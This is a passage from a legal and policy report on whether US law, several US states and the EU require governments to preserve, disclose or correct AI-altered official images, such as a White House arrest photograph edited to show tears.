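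The Presidential Records Act (PRA) probably gives a prompt more protection than the Federal Records Act, under which agency staff could probably clear the chat history. The PRA covers material that staff create in the course of official activities, whether or not they thought it worth preserving. Under that wording, an instruction to make an arrested woman cry in an image is a presidential record as soon as an aide types it, and so are the versions the aide rejects.

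A reasonable argument against this reading is that the Act requires adequate documentation, which need not include every keystroke. Bates accepted that the Act gives the president considerable discretion over how to create and maintain records, and thought that some text messages probably contain no meaningful information. No judge in the litigation over the Act has had to decide whether a prompt qualifies as a record.

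Section 2209, a more specific rule that Congress added in 2014, prohibits staff from creating or sending presidential records through unofficial messaging accounts unless they copy an official account or forward the message to one within 20 days. An aide who sends a colleague three drafts of an altered face over Signal must therefore copy or forward the whole exchange to an official account.

The PRA is hard to enforce. Under the *Armstrong* decisions, courts generally cannot review how a president manages undisputed presidential records, although they can review guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. If the White House acknowledged that the prompt was a record but handled it badly, a court would be unlikely to intervene during the president's term.

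### The Justice Department's case against the Act

The White House counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether the Act is constitutional. The executive branch customarily treats OLC's opinions as binding. According to the complaint the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) later filed, the White House had already decided that the Act was unconstitutional. On April 1, 2026, OLC concluded that it was, and that the president no longer needs to comply with it.

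In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), the argument starts from the principle that every federal statute must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. OLC considered several possible sources and rejected them all:

- *Oversight.* Congress may demand information that helps it legislate. OLC relied on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court required courts to look closely at congressional subpoenas for a president's financial papers. It found no proposed legislation that the PRA was meant to inform, and objected that the Act covers even matters such as pardons, over which Congress has no say.
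- *Preservation.* OLC argued that Congress can preserve documents only to help it legislate, and not for posterity. Nor may Congress assume that presidents will destroy papers in bad faith.
- *Control of agencies.* Congress created the departments and may be able to regulate their files, but the Constitution created the presidency.
- *Spending.* Congress pays for the White House's computers, but OLC denied that this gives it power over what the president writes on them.
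- *Assistance to the president.* Congress may pass laws that help a president carry out official duties. OLC held that the PRA burdens the president instead, by taking up lawyers' time and discouraging advisers from giving frank advice.

History supports part of this argument. For almost two centuries presidents kept, sold or gave away their papers, and Congress bought some of them. When Congress regulated the papers of the Treasury and War departments in 1789, it did not include the president's. OLC treated this record as evidence that Congress never had power over presidential papers. It also compared the PRA to a hypothetical law that it considered plainly invalid, one requiring Supreme Court justices to preserve and hand over their papers.

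The main precedent against OLC's position is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld the statute that put Nixon's records under government control. OLC distinguished the case by arguing that the earlier statute covered one president's records in an emergency, while the PRA covers every president permanently. It added that Nixon had never challenged Congress's power to legislate on the subject, and that the Court's separation of powers reasoning was wrong. OLC then concluded that no part of the Act could survive without the rest, although Congress had included a clause that keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down.

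### The reply: property, precedent and practice

OLC left out the Property Clause, which may be Congress's best source of authority. The clause, in Article IV of the Constitution, lets Congress make rules for "the Territory or other Property belonging to the United States." Both the Congressional Research Service and Bates noted the omission.

The government argued in court that the Property Clause concerns land. Judge Bates rejected this, citing the clause's text and Supreme Court cases that applied it to electricity from a federal dam and to wild animals on federal land. The harder objection to answer is that the clause covers only property that already belongs to the United States, and a president's papers did not. The D.C. Circuit held in 1992 that Nixon had owned his papers and that the government owed compensation for taking them. The government eventually paid his estate $18 million.

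The United States generally owns what its officials produce in their work, and Bates reasoned that Congress could assert that interest in presidential papers before any future president acquired a right to them. Nixon lost property he already had, whereas a president who takes office under the PRA never owns the official records. Even if presidents did have a right to the papers, Bates added, Congress could still take them and pay compensation.

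The argument that federal officials' work belongs to the United States is strong, but it makes OLC's comparison with the Supreme Court harder to dismiss, because the same reasoning seems to cover a justice's drafts. When the government made this point, Bates replied "Perhaps," adding that a law on judicial records would need its own separation of powers analysis. A higher court that disliked the implication might look for a narrower ground.

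One possible basis for the PRA is the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help every branch carry out its powers. Bates held that the clause independently supports the PRA, since preserving records discourages misconduct and lets new presidents learn what their predecessors decided. The Supreme Court had accepted similar purposes in *Nixon v. Administrator*, where it approved of Congress replacing a "hit-or-miss approach" to presidential papers. The Court also considered it important that the papers stayed within the executive branch, as they do under the PRA. Bates treated the case as informative but not binding, because the PRA is a different kind of statute.

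The remaining argument for the Presidential Records Act is that every president from 1978 until 2026 accepted it, including Trump in his first term. OLC also told Congress during the Act's passage that it raised no substantial separation of powers problem. In its 2026 opinion, OLC dismisses that testimony as superseded and argues that one president's acquiescence cannot bind another. That is fair as a rule of constitutional law, but it does not support the claim that the Act is an intolerable burden. The government offered Bates no evidence of how burdensome compliance is.

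Outside the government, Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* found essentially no earlier commentary that questioned the Act, and Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, called OLC's claim extraordinary. The claim does have defenders, including the conservative lawyer Michael Edney, who told NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that it belongs to a long line of efforts to cut back Watergate-era statutes.

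### What the White House told its staff

On April 2, the day after the OLC opinion, White House Counsel David Warrington sent EOP staff new guidance on records. It required them to preserve material related to their work in any medium and not to permanently delete anything saved on an EOP laptop or network. The guidance therefore barred staff from permanently deleting a finished image saved on a White House computer, even though the White House no longer considered the Act binding.

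The guidance was weaker for files that might explain how someone made the image. It required staff to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action or had unique information, and it encouraged staff to copy such information into an email or memo. Bates pointed out that almost no texts would survive, because a message would no longer be unique once someone had summarized it. That is a serious problem for pictures, because a memo recording that an aide "approved the second version" does not show what that version looked like.

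The guidance also lists examples of trivial texts that staff need not keep, such as a note about a typo in a memo. An aide could easily treat a text such as "make her look more upset" as trivial too, though it would be among the best evidence of what the office intended.

### The injunction of May 20, 2026

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued within a week of the OLC opinion. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington filed a second case on April 24. Bates heard the cases together and granted preliminary injunctions in both on May 20.

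The judge found a substantial risk that the White House was no longer fully complying with the Presidential Records Act for three kinds of records: electronic records created on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards. At the hearing, the government's lawyers could not promise that Trump would notify the Archivist before destroying anything. Their evidence showed that the White House archives texts sent from work phones, but it did not cover personal phones.

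The government's constitutional argument also made it easier for the plaintiffs to sue. Because the White House claimed to be acting under the president's own powers and not under the PRA, Bates held that the *Armstrong* limits on judicial review did not apply.

The order that Bates (2026), in *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump*, issued took effect on May 26 and requires the defendants to:

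- comply with the whole Act;
- preserve presidential and vice-presidential records, except where the Act's disposal procedure allows destruction;
- ensure that staff follow the 20-day rule for Signal, WhatsApp and similar services;
- establish or restore retention policies that comply with the Act.

This order binds the EOP, the White House Office, the Office of the Vice President and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The defendants also had to send a copy to every employee whom section 2209 covers. The order in the historians' case names a longer list of offices and officials, including Stephen Miller, the National Security Council and the White House's records office. Law & Crime's *'Established a substantial risk'* reproduces the list.

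Both orders cover the White House Office, including the communications staff who make and post images for the White House account. A file is not exempt because of its form or because AI was used. An aide who deleted the source file for an altered photograph without following the disposal procedure would violate the order as well as the Act. Deleting a prompt would do so only if the prompt is a presidential record, and the orders rely on the Act's definition of that term.

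The orders do not bind Trump or Vance. Courts generally cannot enjoin a president in the performance of official duties, and Bates found it unnecessary to decide whether the same is true of a vice president. Both men post images themselves. If Trump made an AI picture on his own phone and never sent it to an aide, the Act might require him to keep it, but no court order would. An aide who received the picture would have to preserve it.

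Bates denied relief against NARA, the Archivist, the Justice Department and the attorney general because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of them was causing harm. He also refused to make officials report known cases in which Trump had destroyed records, because he considered such an order too intrusive. The public may therefore not learn of a loss until the Archivist takes over the files in 2029.

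### The appeal

The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 16, 2026. Supporters of the injunction included 106 members of Congress, national security veterans and former archivists of the United States. The judges seemed unpersuaded by the government. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over 'sad' push* (2026), relaying a report in *The New York Times*, describes the panel as "deeply doubtful," and one judge called the government's position "sad." The judges pressed the government's lawyer for some limit on a president's authority over official papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

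Judges' questions at oral argument don't always predict the ruling, and the losing side may well ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. As of late November, American Oversight's *American Historical Association et al., v. Trump et al* (2026), the plaintiffs' page on the litigation, listed the case as open and showed no appellate decision. Bates refused to suspend his orders during the appeal, so they presumably still apply.

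If the courts accepted the government's full theory, the White House's copy of the weeping image would belong to Trump. Its preservation would depend on the April guidance, which the White House could withdraw at any time. Noem's copy would remain public property, because the government's lawyers conceded before Bates that executive branch records outside the Executive Office of the President belong to the United States.

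## Who can make the government preserve or correct an image?

People outside the government have few ways to make it preserve an image and almost none to make it correct one. Their strongest tool is a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in which a judge can order an agency to release a file and to preserve it until then. But FOIA doesn't cover the White House Office, which posted the image showing Levy Armstrong weeping. Most of the other options depend on an official who answers to the president.

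| Route | Who can use it | Does it reach the White House Office? | The most it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Records Act | Agency heads and the Archivist; outsiders can sue only to make them act | No | A request that the Attorney General recover or protect records |
| Criminal law | Federal prosecutors | Yes | Prison, fines, loss of office |
| FOIA | Anyone | No | Copies of files that still exist |
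| Information Quality Act | People affected by the information | Doubtful | A correction, if the agency agrees |
| Privacy Act | The person concerned, if a citizen or permanent resident | No | Amendment of a file; damages for financial loss |
| Defamation suit | The person depicted | No, because of federal immunity | Nothing, in most cases |

### Enforcing the Federal Records Act

Section 3106 of title 44 leaves enforcement to officials. An agency head who learns of actual or threatened unlawful removal, alteration or destruction of records must notify the Archivist. If someone has removed records from the agency, the head must also seek their recovery through the Attorney General. If the head fails to act, or took part in the violation, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must tell Congress about the request.

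Posting an altered copy does not trigger these duties, but overwriting the camera file with that copy or deleting the file too early would.

The Supreme Court blocked most private suits to recover government records in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). Journalists wanted notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls as secretary of state, which he had given to the Library of Congress. The Court held that Congress had left the recovery of records to officials, not private plaintiffs. In 1984, Congress required the Archivist to go to the Attorney General when an agency head does not.

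In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit held that private plaintiffs can challenge an agency's recordkeeping rules as inadequate, and can challenge officials who refuse to start the enforcement process. They cannot sue simply because an employee broke adequate rules.

A recent case about text messages shows how little this leaves. In March 2025 senior officials discussed military strikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. American Oversight sued five agency heads and NARA. Judge James Boasberg ruled on its requests that June, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), and rejected most of them:

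- *Better recordkeeping rules.* Each agency already required staff to copy such messages to an official system. Violations by one person at the top of each agency did not amount to an agency policy.
- *Recovery of deleted messages.* American Oversight had argued that deleted Signal messages were gone forever, so Boasberg concluded that no order could bring them back.
- *Preservation during the lawsuit.* The Federal Records Act provides for notification and referral, and Boasberg held that a court could not add a preservation order to those remedies.

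American Oversight won only on messages that still existed. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, required the agency heads to notify the acting Archivist of chats at risk, and the acting Archivist then to ask the Attorney General to protect them. The Attorney General could still refuse. The two sides later agreed to end the case, and the court dismissed it on May 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026).

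A lawsuit over lost photographs would depend heavily on whether the agency discarded them routinely. Boasberg distinguished the Signal case from one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention routinely deleted lower-level employees' email accounts 30 days after they left. A plaintiff could similarly challenge a press office's practice of always discarding camera files after editing. If one officer overwrote one arrest photograph, a court would probably treat it as an isolated violation.

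Plaintiffs seeking a lost photograph would have one advantage over American Oversight, because images tend to be copied and shared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), carrying a *Washington Post* investigation, describes an ICE video producer who filmed arrests in Houston and sent the footage to the team's private chat room. If the producer's own file disappeared, a copy might survive there, on a phone or in a backup. Boasberg acknowledged that forensic work had recovered supposedly lost records in earlier cases, so a plaintiff has reason not to concede that a deleted picture is unrecoverable.

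### Criminal penalties

Two criminal statutes cover the destruction of records. Under section 2071 of title 18, anyone who willfully and unlawfully conceals, removes or destroys a record filed in a public office faces up to three years in prison. An official who had custody of the record also forfeits the office and can't hold another federal office. Section 1519 sets a maximum of 20 years for anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the administration of a federal matter.

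Both statutes require proof of the person's state of mind. A press officer who cleared out old files on a records manager's advice would have a good defense, but one who deleted the camera file after learning that defense lawyers wanted it would face a serious risk of liability.

Only the Justice Department can bring these charges, and a president can pardon the accused. But prosecutors generally have five years to file them, so a later administration could still charge someone who destroyed a file in 2026.

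### Asking for the camera file under FOIA

Anyone can request an agency's records under FOIA without giving a reason. The agency has 20 business days to respond, and the requester can sue if it refuses or misses the deadline. In court, the agency must justify withholding the file. The agency must also supply a record in the requested format if it can readily do so. A requester should therefore ask for the camera file with its embedded data rather than a print or screenshot.

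A FOIA suit can also lead to a preservation order, which the Federal Records Act does not provide. Boasberg said that a FOIA plaintiff sues for particular records, so the case would become pointless if the agency deleted them. Another judge had issued such an order in a FOIA suit against the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency* summarizes a DOGE suit in which American Oversight combined the two approaches. For an altered image, it makes sense to request the files at once and sue under FOIA if the agency stalls.

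The White House Office is outside FOIA because of another part of the *Kissinger* decision. The Act's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, but the Supreme Court read this to exclude the president's immediate staff and units that only advise and assist the president. The public therefore cannot request the White House's copy of the arrest photograph until 2034. Before then, its preservation depends on the Presidential Records Act and on the injunction that Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, described as an effort to protect "America's historical record."

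A requester can still ask the agency for its records. The *Post*'s investigation found that ICE's media team worked closely with the White House, which urged it to produce arrest videos. If the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) emailed the Levy Armstrong photograph to the White House, DHS's copy of the email could show which file the White House received and when.

Agencies also alter pictures themselves. Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*, citing the *Post*, reports that ICE published a photograph of a woman with a pro-ICE sign in Portland, Oregon. DHS released surveillance video proving that the woman was real, but analysts found that someone had digitally removed most of a Spanish curse from the pavement at her feet. FOIA applies fully to an image like this. Records of the editing may also exist, since a DHS inventory, described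 in Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, lists commercial AI tools for making and editing public content.

Exemptions would still limit what a request could obtain. An agency can withhold law enforcement records whose release would interfere with a pending prosecution, and it can protect the identity of its agents. A requester might therefore receive the same pixelated version of the arrest photograph that Noem posted. Prompts and rejected versions look like drafts, which agencies often withhold as part of their internal deliberations. An agency can also answer that it has no such records, since it need not recreate a discarded file and, under the NARA guidance that FedScoop reported, staff need not keep AI material made for "personal convenience."

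No one appears to have published a request for the files behind the Levy Armstrong or Portland images. The closest examples concern other DHS productions, and they have made little progress. Lassiter (2025), in *ASMR*, asked for records about a White House video of a deportation flight that ICE had reposted. According to Lassiter's appeal, DHS headquarters passed the request to ICE without searching its own files. ICE then asked Lassiter to specify a time frame. Steinbaugh (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security ad campaign videos*, asked for everything recorded while filming two DHS advertisements, which is very close to asking for a camera original. DHS acknowledged the request the next day.

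An agency may be wrong when it says it has no records. The Trump Presidential Library, which NARA runs, told *The Washington Post* that it had no direct messages from Trump's first-term Twitter account. The same day, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it told the foundation that it did have them. DHS also said it had no Truth Social messages for Noem, which The Intercept (2026) disputes because Trump is known to message officials on that platform. A requester who receives a "no records" letter about an image should appeal and ask where the agency searched.

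### Asking for a correction

FOIA can lead to the release of the true image but can't make the agency withdraw a false one. The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a 2000 spending law, comes closest to forcing a withdrawal. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidelines on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of the information that agencies disseminate, and it required each agency to adopt its own version and let affected people seek corrections.

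OMB's guidelines count audiovisual material as information, so a photograph can qualify. But their definition of "dissemination" excludes press releases. Some agencies apply this exclusion more narrowly. The Environmental Protection Agency exempts only press material that announces information it has published elsewhere, so a picture that appeared only in a post would not be exempt. An agency that wanted to avoid correcting a posted picture could rely on OMB's broader exclusion and treat the post as a press release.

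If the agency accepts the petition, it judges its own work, and any appeal goes to the same agency. In October 2025 a young man objected to a DHS post that used a video of him, saying he had not done what the caption claimed. Latin Times reported that DHS insisted the video was authentic and that the department had not edited it or used AI. A formal petition would have gone to the same department.

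Courts have mostly refused to let outsiders enforce the Information Quality Act. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged government health advice about sodium and demanded the data behind it. The Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the Act creates no legal right to information or to its correctness, so the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

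### Claims by the person in the picture

According to The Journal's fact check, Kushner told the Associated Press that the weeping image was "outrageous defamation." Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was less confident about a defamation claim when quoted in Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*. Levy Armstrong would have to prove a false statement of fact, and the government could call the picture a parody. Goldman considers that argument sophistry but thinks it could win. She would also have to show that the picture damaged her reputation, which is hard because people might expect someone to cry during an arrest. Because she is probably a public figure, she would also need to prove that the White House knew the picture was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That element looks like the easiest to prove, since whoever added the tears knew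 they were not in the photograph.

Federal immunity is a bigger obstacle than any of these. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes libel and slander. If an employee acted within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as defendant and the libel or slander claim fails. Posting on the official White House account would almost certainly count as part of a communications aide's job.

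The Constitution offers little more help. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included the name and photograph of a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that harm to reputation alone doesn't violate due process.

The Privacy Act of 1974 looks more promising because it mentions photographs. It requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record about a person is accurate before giving it to the public, and it lets people ask agencies to amend their files. But it uses FOIA's definition of an agency, so it covers DHS, which posted the image showing Levy Armstrong's real expression, but not the White House Office, which posted the one showing a false expression. It also applies only to files that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier, and law enforcement agencies can exempt many of those from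 amendment. Under a 2012 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs can recover only for financial loss, not for humiliation.

Its limits on recording political activity may prove more useful. In July 2026, people DHS had tracked sued under a provision that restricts federal files on how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights. The privacy group EPIC says DHS also revoked the plaintiffs' Global Entry travel privileges in retaliation. Someone agents photographed at a protest could bring a similar claim against the agency for keeping the image, but that claim would not get an altered version corrected.

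Levy Armstrong does not appear to have filed a civil suit over the image. But as a criminal defendant she can demand evidence from the prosecution, and a judge can penalize a party that loses it. For example, the November filing that Burris reported used grand jury testimony and audio recordings from the government to dispute a quotation in the indictment. Someone whom the government mocked but never charged would not have this access to evidence.

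### Who polices the publisher?

These routes leave most enforcement to the Archivist and the Attorney General, both of whom the president appoints and can remove. Attorney General Bondi announced Levy Armstrong's arrest on the morning of January 22, 2026, and any request to recover missing arrest images would have gone to her.

Trump dismissed Colleen Shogan as Archivist in February 2025 and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting Archivist. Rubio belonged to the Signal chat about Yemen, so Boasberg's order required him to seek protection for messages in chats he might have joined himself. The Intercept argued that Rubio had shown no interest in whether agencies followed NARA's rules.

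Rubio's permitted time as acting Archivist had also run out by the day of the weeping image. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *National Archives and Records Administration* that NARA had broken the law on vacancies by continuing to list him as acting Archivist from December 4, 2025, in one place until March 1, 2026. The violation ended once there was a nominee.

That nominee, Bradford Wilson, now leads NARA. The Senate confirmed him on August 7, 2026, with strong bipartisan support, according to the National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026). Like Shogan, Wilson is a political scientist. He ran the James Madison Program at Princeton University and earlier worked for two chief justices. The announcement lists no experience in archives or records management.

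By law the president must choose an Archivist for professional qualifications and without regard to party, but can dismiss the Archivist at any time and need only give Congress the reasons. The post is therefore independent by custom more than by law. A determined Archivist could still embarrass an agency by referring a case to the Attorney General, because Congress is automatically notified of the referral.

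The case for stronger private enforcement rests on this conflict of interest. Officials who published a misleading picture have little reason to report that its source file is missing, and their superiors have little reason to pursue them. Winning a lawsuit years later can't restore a deleted file. FOIA requesters also depend on records that only officials can protect.

The argument against letting private parties sue is that Congress deliberately chose administrative enforcement and reaffirmed that choice after *Kissinger*. Agencies make many decisions about what to file and delete. If anyone could contest each one in court, judges would end up managing agency records, and agencies might keep everything to avoid litigation. An enforceable right to corrections could also be misused. Levy Armstrong could use it against a false picture, but a company could use it just as easily against an accurate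 health warning, which is close to what the *Salt Institute* plaintiffs tried to do.

These objections are much stronger against a right to corrections than against a narrow power to preserve evidence. Congress could let judges in Federal Records Act cases order an agency to keep identified files until the dispute ends, as they already can under FOIA. Judges would not have to decide what a picture shows or how an agency should run its filing system. Access needs a different remedy, and three members of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that they would consider measures such as a minimum budget for FOIA offices and a specialized court. Either measure could speed up a request for a camera file, but the White House Office would remain outside FOIA.

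## What do US states and other countries require?

No US state appears to have a law specifically about altered images that public bodies publish. State deepfake laws mostly deal with election messages and sexual images, and would rarely apply to an arrest photograph. Several legislatures have regulated parts of the problem. California makes police keep the first draft of a report written with AI. Utah and the European Union require officials to disclose some uses of AI, and Washington State's public records law can cover the prompts that officials type into AI tools. EU law gives a legal advantage to files in approved digital archives. The UK, Canada and Australia rely on general archives laws, which protect originals to very different degrees.

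### California: keeping the first draft

Axon, which supplies police with Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. It feeds the audio from an officer's body camera, but not the video, to a variant of ChatGPT, which produces a narrative with bracketed placeholders for the officer to resolve. When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, it found that the program saved neither the AI's draft nor any edited version, so once the officer copied the text into the police report, nobody could tell which sentences the officer had written. EFF concluded that police chiefs and outside researchers had no meaningful way to audit the tool, and that Axon had designed it that way.

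If an office alters an arrest photograph with AI and keeps only the result, later viewers can't tell which parts the camera recorded and which the software supplied.

California's SB 524 deals with this problem for police reports. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, which became law on October 10, 2025, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025). An analysis for a California State Assembly committee sets out its main rules:

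- The officer who prepared the report must sign it, to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- The AI program must maintain an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, who used it and what footage it drew on.
- A draft does not count as the officer's official statement.

The report must also name the type of AI program. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes amendments that narrowed the bill's audit trail and limited some duties to "official" reports and "first drafts," so an agency may discard the versions in between. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, the association's executive director, defended the bill by saying that police narratives often become "the default truth, even when they contain errors or biases."

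California's SB 524 is the closest existing model for images because agencies don't have to decide whether AI material counts as a record, the judgment that causes most of the trouble under federal rules. Under NARA's AI memorandum, an agency must consider whether staff saved, circulated or relied on the material. California sets a retention period for the first draft even if the officer rewrote every line and showed it to nobody. It also requires an audit trail, whereas a federal log becomes a record only when an agency captures and uses it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has sections on audit trails and usage reports, but a log of who used the program would not satisfy the California law unless the agency also had the draft.

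Just adding the word "images" to SB 524 would protect the AI's first output instead of the original photograph. When AI writes a police report, the recording comes first, then the AI's draft, then the signed version. The equivalent of a camera original is the body-camera recording, which SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify but does not itself require anyone to keep. In the earlier example of the press officer who got four frightened faces from an AI tool, the "first draft" would be the first of the four. The camera file, the only picture of the real face, would have no protection.

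A law for images would therefore need to differ from SB 524 in several ways:

- It would require the agency to keep the file that went into the tool.
- It would set its own retention period. If the original could go whenever the published version did, a press office that deleted a post after 90 days could delete the camera file too.
- It would cover press offices as well as police, and posts as well as official reports.
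- It would apply only to edits that change what the picture shows, since otherwise every crop would create a new file to keep.
- It would add the prompt to the audit trail, because an AI image editor works from a typed instruction, whereas Draft One works from a recording.

Cost is a weak objection to such a law, because one extra photograph takes up far less space than the body-camera video police already store. A more serious limit is that states cannot impose recordkeeping duties on federal agencies. A Minnesota version of SB 524 would not have applied to Noem's department or the White House, so it would be useful for federal images only as a model for Congress or NARA.

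### Utah: a disclaimer and a certification

Utah requires less, but its law may cover more kinds of records. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or S.B. 180, took effect on May 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law requires each law enforcement agency to have a policy on generative AI. A police report "or other law enforcement record" created partly or wholly with generative AI must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that it is accurate.

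A 2026 amending bill from the Utah Legislature sets out a rule whose wording could cover an arrest photograph that an officer altered with generative AI. But a court might conclude that the legislators had documents in mind, because the rule begins with "a written police report" and requires certification by "the author," a word not usually used for someone who edits a photograph.

If the rule did cover pictures, the certification would do more than the disclaimer. An officer who had used AI to add tears to a face could easily disclose the use of AI, but could not honestly certify the result. However, Utah's law doesn't require the agency to keep a draft or a source file, so a reader would learn that the officer had used AI but have no way to find out what it had changed.

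### Washington State: asking for the prompt

Washington's Public Records Act, though not written for AI, defines public records broadly to include writing about the conduct of government that an agency "prepared, owned, used, or retained." JD Supra's legal commentary *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), in which a court held that automatic logs of internet access on a county's computers were public records. It argues that the case is even stronger for a prompt that an employee deliberately types. Washington therefore seems to treat as a record what NARA would often let a federal employee discard.

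Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, filed public records requests with nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs in installments. Most of the logs showed routine work such as debugging code and formatting spreadsheets, but they also let the reporters identify passages of city documents that ChatGPT had written. A similar request for a press office's image-editing history could produce the prompt and the rejected versions of an image.

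People can obtain only records that still exist. Washington bars an agency from destroying a record once someone has requested it, and a court can award a requester up to $100 a day for a wrongful refusal, a penalty that the federal FOIA lacks. An employee who clears an AI tool's history before anyone requests it may escape both rules. Seattle's policy on generative AI, quoted by MRSC, which advises Washington's local governments, partly addresses this by warning that records AI vendors generate or store may also be public records.

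Washington's cities have been slower to adopt labels. According to HeraldNet's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, doubted that labeling AI text would eventually be necessary, because AI was becoming so common. Her argument is fair for routine emails but weak for photographs, which lose their value as evidence if nobody can tell which ones AI has changed.

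### The EU's duty to label deepfakes

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses an AI system to make or alter a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act calls this user a *deployer*, a term that expressly includes public authorities, so ministries, police forces and town councils have the same duty as companies.

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and that someone could wrongly take for genuine or accurate. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count people's expressions among the things a deepfake can imitate. Under the guidelines, an image can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. If an EU government used AI to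 add tears to an arrest photograph, it would almost certainly have to label the result. The label must be visible when viewers first see the image, so a hidden mark that the AI company embeds in the file is not enough.

The European Commission's guidelines exempt edits that barely affect whether people would trust the picture, such as color correction, noise reduction and even the removal of a passerby. Removing a passerby is more appropriate in a tourism poster than in an official photograph, where that person may be a witness. Under the guidelines, the exemption depends on context, and they warn about substantial background edits to journalistic images. ICE's photograph from Portland, in which someone edited out most of a curse on the pavement, would be a hard case.

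Calling a picture a meme would probably not remove the duty to label it. Satire and art have a lighter rule, which still requires some disclosure but allows a label that does not spoil the work. This rule covers only work that is evidently satirical or artistic. The Commission excludes anything whose nature the audience might find unclear, and it applies the ordinary labeling rule to images that both inform and entertain. A realistic arrest photograph on a government's news feed does not qualify for the lighter rule, because viewers might not recognize it as satire or art and because it also informs.

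The duty still has large gaps:

- *Other software.* Article 50 applies only to AI. An editor who painted the tears by hand would owe no label, and nobody has established which method the White House used.
- *Reposts.* An office that merely shares someone else's deepfake is not its deployer, so a repost like Vance's would create no duty.
- *Private use.* The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A minister might claim this for a picture on a personal account, though the claim would be weak if the picture concerned the minister's work.
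- *Law enforcement.* The duty does not cover uses that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. An undercover operation could qualify. Publicity for an arrest that has already happened probably could not.
- *Defense and national security.* The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for these purposes. A defense ministry might rely on this for altered footage of a strike, although footage released to impress the public arguably serves another purpose.

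The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not postpone the deployers' duty, but it gave companies whose image generators were already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label, so an image from January 2026 would be exempt.

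The Act can also apply to foreign deployers if people use their output in the EU. The Commission interprets this to include deepfakes that a foreign deployer posts on the open internet, provided the deployer foresees an EU audience. The Act exempts foreign public authorities only when they are cooperating with the EU or its members on law enforcement and justice. A new White House deepfake could therefore fall under Article 50, but European regulators are unlikely to fine the US government, which would claim immunity if they tried.

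Enforcement against governments is uncertain even within the EU. National market surveillance authorities supervise most deployers, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But under Article 99(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could be required to label its pictures yet face no fine for failing to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000.

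Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a deployer to keep the original image. Someone who sees the label on an altered arrest photograph knows not to trust the picture, but still needs the original camera file to find out what happened.

### A presumption for archived files in the EU

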